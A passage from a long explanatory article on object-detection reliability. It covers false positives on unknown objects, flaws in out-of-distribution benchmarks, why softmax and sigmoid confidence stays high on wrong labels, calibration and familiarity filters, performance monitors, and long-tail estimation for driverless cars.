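|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 77.2 | 74.4 | 2.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 63.6 | 60.5 | 3.1 |
| YOLOv5-X | 68.9 | 64.2 | 4.7 |
| Co-DETR | 81.3 | 76.3 | 5.0 |
| YOLOv10-X | 71.3 | 64.7 | 6.6 |
| YOLOv9-E | 72.8 | 65.7 | 7.1 |
| RT-DETR | 72.8 | 65.0 | 7.8 |

Detectors with higher COCO scores did not reliably lose fewer points. YOLOv9-E and RT-DETR are far more accurate than Faster R-CNN on COCO, but they lost more than twice as many points. Co-DETR lost fewer points than YOLOv9-E or RT-DETR, even though the researchers had chosen the photographs based on Co-DETR's errors.

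These falls are smaller than those on Natural Adversarial Objects partly because 5,000 of the 8,772 photographs are the original ones. A false positive also lowers mAP only if it scores higher than some correct detections, so a detector can draw thousands of low-scoring boxes on the new photographs without lowering its mAP. Many of YOLOv9-E's false positives scored high enough to lower it. Over the full range of IoU requirements, its mAP fell from 55.6 on COCO to 50.2 on COCO-FP. When Liu and colleagues left out boxes on the added photographs that scored above 0.3, it rose to 54.5. Those boxes therefore caused about four-fifths of the loss, and a user who set the score threshold at 0.3 would see all of them.

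Naming the unwanted objects did not help much. Liu and colleagues gave open-vocabulary detectors the names of the 50 new categories as well as COCO's 80. On COCO-FP, a version of YOLO-World-X not trained on COCO improved only from 57.4 to 58.1. Grounding DINO-B fell from 71.0 to 66.9, although the researchers warn of a known problem with how this detector handles added categories.

Like Natural Adversarial Objects, COCO-FP contains photographs picked because they fool a detector, and they come from the most troublesome categories. Researchers can use it to compare detectors, but not to estimate how many false alarms to expect from a camera in a particular place.

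### Correct detections counted as errors

Some researchers add a filter that runs after the detector and tries to reject boxes around unknown objects. Montoya and colleagues report that researchers relied on a single benchmark to evaluate these filters, published in 2022 with a method called VOS. The benchmark takes detectors trained on Pascal VOC or on BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes, and runs them on photographs from COCO and Open Images that supposedly contain none of the listed classes. It therefore counts every box on these photographs as wrong.

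The filter scores each box for how unfamiliar it looks and rejects boxes that score above a cut-off. Researchers set the cut-off so that the filter accepts 95% of boxes on familiar photographs. They then measure the share of boxes it accepts on the "unknown" photographs. This share is the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, or FPR95, and lower is better.

In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, Wu, He and colleagues (2025) extend their group's earlier work on "hallucinations" in YOLO detectors, meaning confident boxes on objects outside the class list. They found that some of the "unknown" photographs contain listed objects. Suppose a detector returns 100 boxes on these photographs, 87 around unknown objects and 13 around real cars. The filter accepts 40 of the 87 and 12 of the 13. The benchmark counts all 52 as errors and reports an FPR95 of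 52%. But the filter was right to accept the 12 cars, so the true rate is 40/87, or 46%. A better detector would find more of the cars, which would make the reported figure worse.

The real figures are similar. Wu and colleagues examined the 1,852 photographs from Open Images and found 220 objects on the class list in 104 of them. These objects made up 12.75% of the detections by the detector trained on VOC and 13.77% of those by the detector trained on BDD100K. Removing the 104 photographs lowered FPR95 by 9.85 and 5.58 percentage points, respectively.

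Wu and colleagues found the listed objects by running another detector, trained on more than 500 Open Images categories, so that detector's errors affect the count. Montoya and colleagues checked by hand and also found a substantial overlap. In the benchmark's "unknown" photographs for detectors trained on VOC, they found people or parts of people in 106 images and dining tables in 142. The original annotators had labelled the spoons, glasses and food on the tables, but not the tables themselves.

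The familiar photographs have the opposite problem, because some of them contain unknown objects. Wu and colleagues estimate that 16.5% of the BDD100K test photographs and 8.7% of the VOC ones do. If the filter may reject 5 boxes in 100, and the three most unfamiliar ones surround camels that the detector has labelled "horse", the benchmark counts rejecting the camels as three of the five permitted mistakes, even though it is correct. The cut-off therefore ends up looser than it should be, and the filter accepts more unknown objects everywhere.

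Wu and colleagues also recommend reporting results without unusual examples of listed classes, such as birds with rare shapes or colours. On VOC, leaving these out lowered the FPR95 of one of the best filters from 53.8% to 44.7%. Unlike removing mislabelled photographs, this excludes real mistakes, such as rejecting a rare bird as unknown, so the lower figure describes an easier task.

### Training on look-alikes

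The same researchers tried to stop detectors from drawing the wrong boxes in the first place. They collected about 2,000 photographs of objects that resemble the listed classes but do not belong to them, and continued training the detector on these together with the original training photographs. Everything in the new photographs counted as background. The training program minimised

total loss = loss on the original photographs + λ × loss on the look-alikes

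where the loss measures how far the detector's output is from the desired one, and λ sets how much the look-alikes matter.

The researchers took the look-alikes from Caltech 256, an older image collection, and built two new test sets from Open Images so that the two sources would not overlap. Each test set has 1,000 photographs. One contains unknown objects similar to the listed classes, and the other contains very different objects or scenes with no recognisable object. Wu and colleagues then counted the boxes with a score of at least 0.25, where a perfect detector would return none. For detectors trained on BDD100K, the counts on the similar objects were:

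| Detector | Original | With a filter | After training on look-alikes | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | 701 | 363 | 133 | 80 |
| Faster R-CNN | 2,576 | 1,302 | 394 | 207 |
| RT-DETR | 3,145 | 1,952 | 967 | 525 |

The filter here compares a box's internal features with those of its nearest neighbours among familiar boxes. For all three detectors, training on look-alikes removed more wrong boxes than the filter did, and it adds no running time. Comparisons between rows are less informative, because a score of 0.25 does not mean the same thing for every detector.

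The improvement was smaller for detectors trained on VOC. YOLOv10's count on similar objects fell from 946 to 326 after the extra training, and Faster R-CNN's fell from 2,150 to 1,201. The filter also remained weak. The best one accepted between 49% and 70% of the wrong boxes that YOLOv10 still drew after the extra training, depending on the test.

For YOLOv10 trained on BDD100K, the extra training lowered mAP on familiar photographs by about one point. The average score of the boxes on similar unknown objects fell from 0.46 to 0.29 during that training. If the scores of real pedestrians also fell, some could drop below a user's threshold of 0.25 with almost no effect on mAP, which does not depend on that threshold. Wu and colleagues do not report the retrained detectors' recall at 0.25.

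They do report it for another change to Faster R-CNN, which made the detector discard a box whenever "background" scored higher than every listed class. On BDD100K, mAP fell only from 26.4 to 25.2, concealing a drop in recall from 71.6% to 63.9%. Precision rose from 61.3% to 76.2%. Many of the discarded boxes were in places with small, partly hidden or badly lit objects, where extra misses are most dangerous for a driving system.

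The extra training also works by teaching the detector to ignore unknown objects, as ordinary training already does with unlabelled rubbish bins. That is acceptable in a fire alarm but may not be in a car. Detectors trained on BDD100K had mistaken animals for pedestrians. After Wu and colleagues trained on 100 photographs of horses, the number of "pedestrian" boxes on about 900 other horse photographs fell from over 1,000 to roughly 300. On a larger test set of 1,500 horse photographs, 64 training examples removed more than 60% of the wrong boxes and 200 removed more than 80%. This is a quick way to correct a known confusion. But if nothing else in the car responds to a horse, the car now gets no warning at all, whereas the wrong label might have made it brake.

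Some errors remained after both the training and the filter. A YOLO detector trained on VOC labelled a white tiger cub "cat", a bear sculpture in clothes "person", an offshore drilling platform "boat" and a monkey on grass "bird". Wu and colleagues attribute the last two errors partly to the background. Maps of the image regions that influenced YOLOv10 suggest that trees and grass in the background also contributed to many other false "bird" boxes.

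*Natural Adversarial Objects* reached a different conclusion about EfficientDet-D7. Replacing the background barely affected its labels, while shuffling patches inside the box showed that it relied heavily on fine texture. Both findings can be true because they concern different detectors and training datasets. They also involve different kinds of error, and a "bird" box produced by grass alone probably tells us little about a photograph in which a coin looks like a clock.

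### Near, far and farther unknowns

Wu and colleagues' counts fall whenever a detector draws fewer boxes, so they can't show whether it has overlooked something important. FPR95 doesn't account for overlooked objects either, because an object without a box never reaches the filter. The Faster R-CNN that returned no box for 59% of the images in one test set was part of the VOS benchmark, so its FPR95 on that set came from the other 41%.

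Montoya and colleagues designed *FindMeIfYouCan* to measure what detectors do with the unknown objects themselves. They removed photographs containing listed objects from the VOS benchmark, added new photographs, and checked the images by hand. The new benchmark has 7,767 photographs in three groups. Two groups are for detectors trained on VOC. The "near" group has objects that resemble a listed class, such as zebras (which resemble horses), foxes (dogs) and laptops (televisions), and the "far" group has the other unknown objects. The third group, "farther", is for detectors trained on BDD100K, whose street scenes look less like the test photographs than VOC's images do.

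Each labelled unknown object then has one of three outcomes. Of 100 such objects, for example, the detector might draw a well-placed box around 40 and miss the other 60. Of the 40 it boxes, the filter might mark 15 "unknown" and leave a label from the class list on the other 25.

- Unknown recall, the share correctly marked "unknown", is 15/100, or 15%.
- The normalised open-set error, the share left with a listed label, is 25/100, or 25%. Dividing by the number of unknown objects makes results comparable between test sets, which the older count of such errors does not allow.
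- Unknown precision is the share of "unknown" boxes that surround a labelled unknown object. If the filter also marks five boxes around shadows "unknown", it is 15/20, or 75%.

Montoya and colleagues also calculate average precision for the "unknown" label, as they would for an ordinary class. Subtracting the first two measures from 100% gives the share of objects ignored. The table shows this share for two detectors on COCO photographs, each detector with a filter that suits it.

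| Detector | Group | Marked "unknown" | Given a listed label | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | Near | 16.5% | 27.2% | 56.3% |
| YOLOv8 | Far | 10.1% | 14.2% | 75.7% |
| YOLOv8 | Farther | 1.7% | 3.9% | 94.4% |
| RT-DETR | Near | 22.8% | 0.9% | 76.3% |
| RT-DETR | Far | 6.6% | 0.7% | 92.7% |
| RT-DETR | Farther | 25.0% | 0.2% | 74.8% |

"Ignored" includes objects whose box was too badly placed to match (IoU below 0.5). Even so, both detectors failed to locate most of the unknown objects in every group. A filter can't fix this, because it can only change the label on a box the detector has already drawn.

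Unlisted objects that resemble a listed class are the easiest to find but the most likely to receive a listed label. A zebra looks enough like a horse for a detector to box it, and the resemblance also makes "horse" a likely label. Montoya and colleagues conclude that objects less like the listed classes are harder because detectors mostly ignore them. In image classification, the objects that resemble a listed class are harder. A classifier must always give an answer, so it can't ignore a strange object, and a very unfamiliar one is easier to tell apart from the listed classes.

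The results support this conclusion for near and far objects, but less clearly for the farther group. YOLOv8 follows the pattern, but RT-DETR boxed a larger share of the farther objects than of the far ones on the COCO photographs. The table also uses different photographs and detectors for the farther group, and those detectors have a different class list and were trained on driving scenes. A cleaner comparison would test one detector on all three kinds of object.

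The older metrics could make a system look safe when it missed nearly all unknown objects. With one filter, the Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K had an FPR95 of 15.8% on the farther photographs from COCO, which means the filter rejected about 84% of the detector's boxes there while keeping 95% of those on familiar photographs. Yet the system correctly marked only 4.2% of the labelled unknown objects, because the detector had drawn no usable box around most of the rest.

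These percentages also depend on the detector's threshold. A lower threshold would pass more boxes to the filter, which could then find more of the unknown objects but would probably also pick up more shadows and reflections.

Finally, the newer metrics need complete labels. If a system correctly marks an unlabelled suitcase "unknown", unknown precision counts this as a mistake. *Open-Set Object Detection Using Classification-free Object Proposal and Instance-level Contrastive Learning* (2022) therefore reports only recall for unknown objects on VOC and COCO, and adds a test on GraspNet-1Billion, where annotators labelled every object. For most photographs, nobody has settled what counts as an object. *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* (2022), an earlier version of *Rethinking Open-Set Object Detection*, gives the example of a car's tyres. If the tyres count as separate objects, a detector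 that boxes only the car misses four unknown objects, and if they don't, one that also boxes the tyres makes four false positives.

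## Why the confidence score stays high when the label is wrong

When a detector labels a zebra "horse", the score can be as high as for a real horse. The score measures how strongly the evidence in the box favours one listed class over the others, not how familiar the object is. An object unlike anything in the training photographs therefore scores high if it resembles one listed class much more than the rest.

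### From raw scores to confidence

For each candidate box, the network calculates a raw score for every class, which can be any positive or negative number. Faster R-CNN converts these into confidence scores between 0 and 1 with the softmax formula:

confidence in a class = e^(its raw score) / sum of e^(raw score) over all classes

The constant e is about 2.718. Suppose a detector has only three options, with raw scores of 6 for "car", 1 for "person" and 2 for "background". The three powers of e are 403.4, 2.7 and 7.4, which add up to 413.5, so the confidence in "car" is 403.4 / 413.5 = 0.98. Other raw scores give these results:

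| Change to the raw scores | Car | Person | Background | Confidence in "car" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0.98 |
| Halved | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Doubled | 12 | 2 | 4 | above 0.999 |
| Lowered by 10 | −4 | −9 | −8 | 0.98 |

Halving or doubling the raw scores changes the confidence but not the top-scoring label or the ratios between the scores. An input with the same pattern of evidence, but more of it, therefore gets a higher confidence score, even if no real car in the training photographs produced such large numbers.

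Lowering every raw score by 10 doesn't change the confidence, because softmax uses only the differences between the scores. So a box with little evidence for any class can have the same confidence as a box with strong evidence for a car.

Training tends to widen these differences. For a labelled car, the loss that training reduces is usually −ln(confidence in "car"). This loss is 0.20 at a confidence of 0.82, 0.025 at 0.98, and 0.0004 with the doubled scores. After the detector labels every training example correctly, larger raw scores still reduce the loss. On new photographs the detector makes more mistakes, but the differences between its raw scores remain large.

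*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (Nitsch, Itkina et al., 2020) gives the example of a network trained on pedestrians, cars, trucks and cyclists that labels a deer "car" with high confidence. The paper attributes such errors to the fast growth of the exponential function in softmax.

A low softmax score is not a reliable sign of an unfamiliar object either. If "truck" is added to the list above and also has a raw score of 6, the confidence in "car" falls to 0.49. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues point out in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) that classifiers with hundreds of classes often divide their confidence among similar classes in this way. An ordinary van might therefore score 0.49, lower than a zebra's 0.98.

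### Inputs far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that for many networks this confidence can get arbitrarily close to 1. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. The theorem covers classifiers built from ReLUs (or a close variant), fully connected and convolutional layers, and common ways of pooling their results.

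The possible inputs to such a network fall into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, every raw score changes linearly with the input. If all of an input's values are multiplied by a growing number α, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from then on each raw score changes at a constant rate. For example, if the raw scores there are 0.5α + 1 for "car" and 0.2α + 3 for "person", the difference is 0.3α − 2. With only these two classes, the confidence in "car" is then 0.73 at α = 10, 0.98 at α = 20 and 0.99995 at α = 40.

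According to the theorem, for almost every starting input, the softmax confidence in some class approaches 1 as α grows. The theorem applies if, in every region, no two classes have raw scores that respond identically to every change in the input. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition that a normally trained network would hardly ever violate.

The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values have a maximum, so Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not apply directly to images. It also doesn't cover the attention layers of transformer detectors. But it does show that nothing in the design of a ReLU network makes its confidence fall as inputs become less familiar. Confidence does fall in some other designs, such as radial basis function networks, where each raw score depends on the input's distance to stored examples. Hein and colleagues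 show that when an input is far from all of these examples, the network's confidence is nearly equal for every class.

Ordinary images can also produce unusually large numbers inside a network. Many detectors use batch normalisation, which subtracts a feature's average from its value and divides the result by the feature's typical spread. Both figures come from the training photographs. If a feature averaged 10 with a spread of 2, an ordinary value of 12 becomes 1, but a value of 20 from a strange object becomes 5. *SAFE* (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research which found that such oversized values spread through the network and can produce very high raw scores for a wrong label. The effect resembles the doubling in the table.

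### Separate scores for each class

Many later detectors give each class its own yes-or-no test, using the sigmoid formula:

confidence in a class = 1 / (1 + e^(−its raw score))

The sigmoid turns a raw score of 6 into 0.998 and a raw score of −4 into 0.02, whatever the other classes' scores are. This avoids one weakness of softmax, which can give a class a high score even when every raw score is low. If the raw scores are −4, −9 and −8, softmax gives the best class 0.98, while the sigmoid gives every class a score close to 0.

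A sigmoid can still give an unfamiliar object a high score. In the last layer of a typical network, the raw score is a weighted sum of features. Suppose the sum for "horse", with invented weights, is

raw score = 2 × legs + 5 × mane + 2 × long head − 5

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. A horse gets 4, which the sigmoid turns into 0.98. A cow has no mane, so it gets −1, or 0.27, and a bush gets −5, or 0.007. A zebra gets 4, the same as the horse. Its stripes don't count against it, because no training photograph showed a striped animal of this shape that was not a horse, so training had no reason to give stripes a negative weight. If the zebra's stiff mane makes that feature 2 instead of 1, the raw score rises to 9 and the confidence to 0.9999.

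Hendrycks and colleagues tested sigmoid scores on classifiers trained on Pascal VOC and COCO. The unfamiliar images came from 20 categories in a larger version of ImageNet that appear in neither collection. They ranked all images by their highest raw score, which gives the same order as the highest sigmoid score. When they compared random pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image, the familiar one ranked higher about 90% of the time. The two groups still overlapped considerably. A cut-off that put 95% of one group on the correct side put 36% of the other group on the wrong side for VOC, and 40% for COCO.

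### Why background examples don't cover unknown objects

Unlike most classifiers, a detector trains on many examples of "none of these". In *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) note that candidate boxes without a listed object can outnumber those with one by about 1,000 to 1 in training. They argue that this keeps detectors from becoming drastically overconfident about unfamiliar objects.

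To test this, they calculated an uncertainty for each image by averaging 1 − score over its three most confident boxes. They then compared 45,000 images that contained COCO's classes with 110,000 that did not. For Faster R-CNN, an image without listed objects had the higher uncertainty in 94.1% of random pairs. The result depended on the source of these images:

| Images without listed objects | Share of pairs in the correct order |
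|---|---|
| Street numbers (SVHN) | 99.8% |
| Animals and plants (iNaturalist) | 97.6% |
| Everyday scenes (Objects365) | 83.7% |

The background examples therefore help most with images very different from COCO. With Objects365, which contains the same kind of everyday scenes as COCO, about one pair in six was in the wrong order.

The "horse" formula suggests that background examples lower the scores only of features they contain. If the training photographs contain thousands of bushes and rubbish bins, the detector learns that leaves and lids do not indicate a horse. It does not learn to discount a mane, because manes appeared only on horses. Background examples therefore do not cover an unknown object that shares distinctive features with a listed class.

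The test by Oksuz and colleagues also gives one uncertainty value for the whole image. If a photograph contains three clearly visible cars and a deer, the cars make that value low even if the detector labels the deer "car".

### Calibration on familiar and changed data

Detectors are often miscalibrated even on familiar data. *Beyond Classification* calls modern detectors "intrinsically miscalibrated" and finds that equally accurate detectors can differ in calibration. On medium-sized objects in COCO, for example, the one-stage detectors RetinaNet and FCOS were equally accurate, but FCOS was better calibrated.

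Some of the error appears during post-processing, after the network has produced its scores. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) finds that Faster R-CNN's class scores are too low before post-processing and too high afterwards. Post-processing keeps only some of the boxes, so scores that are well calibrated across all candidate boxes may be wrong for the ones that remain.

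A change of data can also make the scores unreliable. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors used on new kinds of images, reports that calibration often fails in such cases. The scores can become too high or too low, and the error can differ between classes, object sizes and parts of the image. The target recogniser that estimated its accuracy at 90% but was right about 25% of the time may have produced scores that were too high for this reason.

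Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, measured calibration on both kinds of data. They trained one version of Deformable DETR, a transformer detector, on COCO and another on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. Their measure compares scores with IoU, so boxes that score 0.8 should have an average IoU of 0.8. A box that matches no object counts as having an IoU of 0. The error is the average gap, in percentage points.

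They also corrected the scores with isotonic regression, which uses labelled images to learn how to adjust each score. For example, if boxes scored around 0.9 have an average overlap of 0.6, it lowers 0.9 to 0.6. It never reverses the order of two scores. For comparison, they included Cal-DETR, which is designed to improve calibration during training.

| Test images | No correction | Isotonic regression | Cal-DETR |
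|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 12.7 | 7.7 | 11.6 |
| COCO with added noise, blur and similar faults | 14.6 | 10.7 | 13.8 |
| Obj45K (photographs from Objects365) | 16.4 | 17.2 | 18.8 |
| Cityscapes | 20.3 | 9.0 | 21.3 |
| Cityscapes with similar faults | 21.4 | 16.4 | 23.0 |
| Cityscapes with simulated fog | 18.5 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

On ordinary COCO images, the correction removed about two-fifths of the error. On Obj45K, which has the same classes but comes from another collection, it made the error slightly larger. A second measure, which averages the gap for each box separately, did improve on Obj45K, from 35.8 to 33.3, so the correction kept some of its benefit there but lost most of it.

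The correction worked almost as well in the foggy street scenes as in clear ones. Fog changes how a scene looks, but the streets, camera and annotators stay the same. Obj45K may change all of these at once, which could explain the difference, although the experiment did not test each change separately.

Kuzucu and colleagues also tried the reverse, measuring the expected calibration error, which compares scores with precision. Deformable DETR's error on COCO was 12.8 points without correction. The same correction method reduced the error to 1.3 when learned from other COCO images but increased it to 14.2 when learned from Objects365 images.

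More varied training images do not necessarily make confidence scores more reliable. *Improving Single Domain-Generalized Object Detection* (2024) reports that artificially varying the training images made a Faster R-CNN more accurate on new kinds of images but worsened its calibration on both familiar and new ones. Calibration on new images improved only when the researchers also trained the detector to give consistent results for the original and altered versions of an image.

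### Rescaling the scores

Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same number T before applying softmax or the sigmoid. With T = 2, raw scores of 6, 1 and 2 become 3, 0.5 and 1, which lowers the confidence in "car" from 0.98 to 0.82. Developers choose the T that best fits labelled images the detector did not train on. They do not have to retrain the detector, and the extra calculation takes almost no time.

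In tests by Kuzucu and colleagues, a single T reduced Deformable DETR's error on COCO only from 12.7 to 12.5. Using a separate T for each class and leaving out very low-scoring boxes reduced it to 10.6. Platt scaling, which also adds a constant to each raw score, reduced it to 9.6, and isotonic regression reduced it to 7.7. Isotonic regression also brought the errors of 13 other detectors, which had ranged from 10.6 to 34.4, below 9 with almost no change in accuracy.

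These are good results for a method that takes so little compute, as long as the images stay similar. Rescaling cannot help much with unknown objects, because it works only on the numbers the detector has already produced. If a zebra and a horse have the same raw scores, they also have the same scores after rescaling. Lowering both to 0.82 may bring the average confidence closer to the detector's actual accuracy, but you still can't tell from the scores which label is wrong. Hein and colleagues similarly note that, in their theorem, dividing by T only means that an input has to lie further from the training data to reach the same confidence.

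### Asking several networks

An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train separately, starting from different random numbers. The networks should mostly agree on familiar objects, but they may disagree on an unfamiliar one because the training photographs did not determine the answer. If five networks give a deer "car" scores of 0.95, 0.20, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.10, the average is 0.51, and the wide spread is itself a sign that the label may be wrong.

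Five networks take about five times as long to train and to run. Dropout sampling avoids the extra training by running one network many times on the same image, with a random part of the network switched off each time, and comparing the results. Nitsch and colleagues used 100 runs per image in their comparison and consider the method unsuitable for real-time systems with limited computing power. If one run takes 10 milliseconds, 100 runs one after another take a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres. A detector also has to match boxes between runs, because the boxes' positions vary.

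The five networks can all agree on a wrong label. If they all learned from photographs in which only horses had manes, they may all label the zebra "horse" with a score of 0.98. These methods also don't always improve calibration. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested detectors that draw three-dimensional boxes and found that ensembles and dropout sampling had poorly calibrated scores on familiar data and reduced accuracy.

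### Measuring familiarity separately

Another approach keeps the confidence score unchanged and calculates a second score for how familiar each box looks, which is used to filter out unfamiliar ones. Wilson and colleagues compared several of these filters on a Faster R-CNN, using the VOS benchmark described earlier. The table shows each filter's FPR95, the share of boxes on supposedly unlisted objects that it wrongly accepts.

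| Filter | VOC detector, Open Images | VOC detector, COCO | BDD100K detector, Open Images | BDD100K detector, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 73.1% | 71.0% | 79.0% | 80.9% |
| Energy score | 58.7% | 56.9% | 55.0% | 60.1% |
| VOS | 51.3% | 47.5% | 35.5% | 44.3% |
| SAFE | 20.1% | 47.4% | 16.0% | 32.6% |

A cut-off on the confidence score let through more than 70% of these boxes in every test. Some of the "unlisted" objects are actually listed, so the figures are probably too high, but all the filters were tested on the same photographs.

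The energy score restores information that softmax discards. It uses

familiarity = ln(sum of e^(raw score) over all classes)

and the energy is the negative of this number. For raw scores of 6, 1 and 2, the familiarity is 6.0. For −4, −9 and −8, it is −4.0, although softmax gives both boxes a confidence of 0.98. Developers need only the raw scores and some familiar images to set the cut-off, and the calculation adds almost no time. The highest raw score works in a similar way. In Hendrycks and colleagues' tests of classifiers for ImageNet and a collection of scenes, it separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than softmax confidence did on average.

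However, both methods work only if unfamiliar objects produce low raw scores. If a strange object produces unusually large ones, such as 12, 2 and 4, its familiarity is 12.0, twice that of the real car.

Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS) changes the training. It describes the features of each class as a cloud of points, generates artificial points at the cloud's sparse outer edge, and trains the detector to give them a different energy from real objects. Developers have to retrain the detector but don't need photographs of unknown objects, and running it takes little more computation than before. In the table, VOS did better than the energy score alone in every test but still let through between 36% and 51% of the boxes. The artificial points lie near the listed classes, but real unknown objects may produce features elsewhere.

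Other researchers generate whole images instead of features. Hein and colleagues trained classifiers to give equal confidence to all classes on images of random noise and on versions of those images altered slightly to be as misleading as possible. They report that this also lowered confidence on unrelated photographs. Nitsch and colleagues trained a second network to generate images that were hard for their road-user classifier to assign to any class. They then compared each new object's features with the typical values for its predicted class. The method worked better than ordinary training and did not slow the classifier down, but they tested it on cropped images of single objects, so the classifier did not have to locate the objects.

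SAFE, or Sensitivity-Aware Features, adds a small network to a detector that has already been trained. For each box, the network takes in features from four of the detector's layers where, according to Wilson and colleagues, unfamiliar objects tend to produce abnormal values. The researchers trained the network to distinguish the features of ordinary training photographs from those of the same photographs with faint noise added, designed to disturb the detector. The detector did not change, so its accuracy stayed the same.

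Using features from the four selected layers instead of all 60 layers of the same type lowered the FPR95 on Open Images from 26.7% to 20.1% with the VOC detector. SAFE needs access to the inside of the detector and only works if the detector has layers of this type. Developers also have to choose the strength of the noise, which may be hard without examples of unfamiliar objects. Wilson and colleagues used a strength of 8 for one network and 1 for another.

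SAFE's large advantage on Open Images did not hold in every test. With the VOC detector and COCO photographs, its FPR95 was almost the same as VOS's. In random pairs of familiar and unfamiliar boxes, SAFE put 80.3% in the correct order, while VOS put 88.7%. A filter that performs very well on one set of unfamiliar photographs therefore still needs testing on others.

A system can also reject an entire image and ask a person to look at it. Oksuz and colleagues did this when the average uncertainty of the three most confident boxes exceeded a cut-off. They had no unfamiliar images for choosing the cut-off, so they used ordinary photographs with all the labelled objects blacked out. Their cut-off scored 87.7% on a measure that combines the rates of correctly accepted and correctly rejected images, compared with 83.2% for a cut-off that accepts 95% of familiar images. However, one strange region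 can make the system discard every correct box in the image, while the deer among the cars may still be accepted.

### Objects without a score

All of these methods need a box to work on. If a detector never draws a box around a pedestrian, there is no score to rescale, average or compare, so low confidence cannot reveal the miss. The usual way of evaluating calibration also ignores missed objects, a known fault listed in *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026).

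Kuzucu and colleagues corrected the confidence scores of Co-DETR, one of the most accurate detectors at the time. On COCO, with suitable thresholds, 89.9% of its boxes were correct, and it found 77.3% of the objects. The other 22.7% had no matching box in the output. The detector may have drawn boxes for some of these objects that scored below the threshold, and it may never have drawn boxes for others.

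A monitor can look for missed objects by using information beyond the boxes the detector returns. Some monitors, like the stereo system in *Failing to Learn*, try to find individual missed objects. *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020) instead presents a network that estimates a detector's mAP over the last 10 frames of video. Since mAP falls when a detector misses listed objects, the estimate reflects misses as well as false positives.

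The monitor uses the detector's internal feature maps, which cover the whole image, including areas without boxes. Rahman and colleagues trained a detector on one collection of driving images and ran it on a second, labelled collection, from which the monitor learned which features went with high or low mAP. They then tested the monitor on a third collection. The second collection has to differ from the first so that the monitor is trained on cases where the detector performs badly. A Faster R-CNN trained on KITTI had an mAP of 66.0 on other KITTI images, but 44.8 on BDD100K and 44.0 on images from the driverless-car company Waymo.

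The monitor placed each group of 10 frames in one of five mAP ranges. For Faster R-CNN, it chose the wrong range in 18% to 35% of cases, depending on the collections. A simpler monitor that used only the scores, sizes and overlaps of the returned boxes was wrong in 39% to 59% of cases. The feature maps evidently contained information about the detector's performance that was missing from its boxes.

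This monitor needs a second labelled dataset and another network running alongside the detector. It can warn that detection has become unreliable, but not that the detector has missed a pedestrian on the left. Its estimate can also stay high when the detector misses a single important object in otherwise easy frames. Because mAP ignores unlisted objects that the detector draws no box around, a monitor trained to predict mAP does not learn to report them.

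### From a graded score to yes or no

Before anyone sees the output, the detector removes any remaining boxes that score below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.70, a box that scores 0.69 disappears, and if the display shows only labels, a box that scores 0.71 looks the same as one that scores 0.99.

Some such cut-off is necessary because a detector can return far more boxes than there are objects. ATSS, a one-stage detector, returns an average of 86.4 boxes per COCO image when it keeps up to 100, while the images contain an average of 7.3 labelled objects. Oksuz and colleagues found that the threshold that best balanced misses, false positives and badly placed boxes was about 0.30 for ATSS and 0.70 for Faster R-CNN. At those settings, both returned about six boxes per image. A company that replaces one detector with another and keeps the old threshold could therefore get far more false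 alarms or far more misses.

The best threshold also depends on the images. When Kuzucu and colleagues chose thresholds for Deformable DETR using Objects365 instead of COCO, the detector's combined error on COCO rose from 57.3 to 61.5 out of 100. The detector drew the same candidate boxes, but the Objects365 thresholds kept a worse selection of them.

Improving the scores helps the user only if the display shows them or if the change moves boxes across the threshold. Suppose temperature scaling lowers the zebra's "horse" score from 0.98 to 0.82. At a threshold of 0.5, the "horse" box still appears. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would remove it, but would also remove every real horse that scores below 0.9.

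## Rare objects and situations on the road

A driverless car's software uses the detector's labels to predict where each object will go, then steers or brakes without waiting for anyone to check them. Developers can train the detector on millions of cars, cyclists and pedestrians, but roads also carry loose tyres, escaped horses, overturned lorries and people in costumes. Each of these is rare, but there are so many kinds that a car that drives far enough will keep meeting some of them. A few kinds of object make up most of what a car meets, and a very long list of other kinds makes up the rest, a pattern engineers call the long tail.

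### Estimating what is missing from the list

Nobody can count the kinds of object that a fleet has never met, but a simple formula estimates how often it will meet one. Statisticians call it the Good-Turing estimate, after the wartime codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

chance that the next object is of a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of objects seen

Suppose a company's cars record 10,000 unusual objects, which engineers sort into 400 types, and 150 of those types appear only once. The chance that the next unusual object is of a new type is then about 150 / 10,000, or 1.5%. If the cars record 2,000 unusual objects the next day, about 30 will be of types not among the original 400.

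This works because any of the 10,000 objects in the record could have been the last to arrive. Had it arrived last, it would have been new only if the record contained no other object of its type, which is true of 150 of the objects.

More driving only slowly lowers the chance that the next object is of a new type, because it also adds types that have been seen only once. If ten times as much driving increases the record to 100,000 objects and the number of types seen once to 600, the chance falls by only 60%, to 0.6%.

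The estimate assumes that each object is an independent draw from a mix that doesn't change. Ten images of the same mattress, taken as the car drives past, are not ten independent observations. If the fleet moves from Phoenix to a snowy city, or a new kind of scooter goes on sale, an estimate based on the old record will probably be too low. The estimate also depends on how finely the engineers divide objects into types. Many more types will appear only once if they separate llamas from alpacas than if they count every animal as one type.

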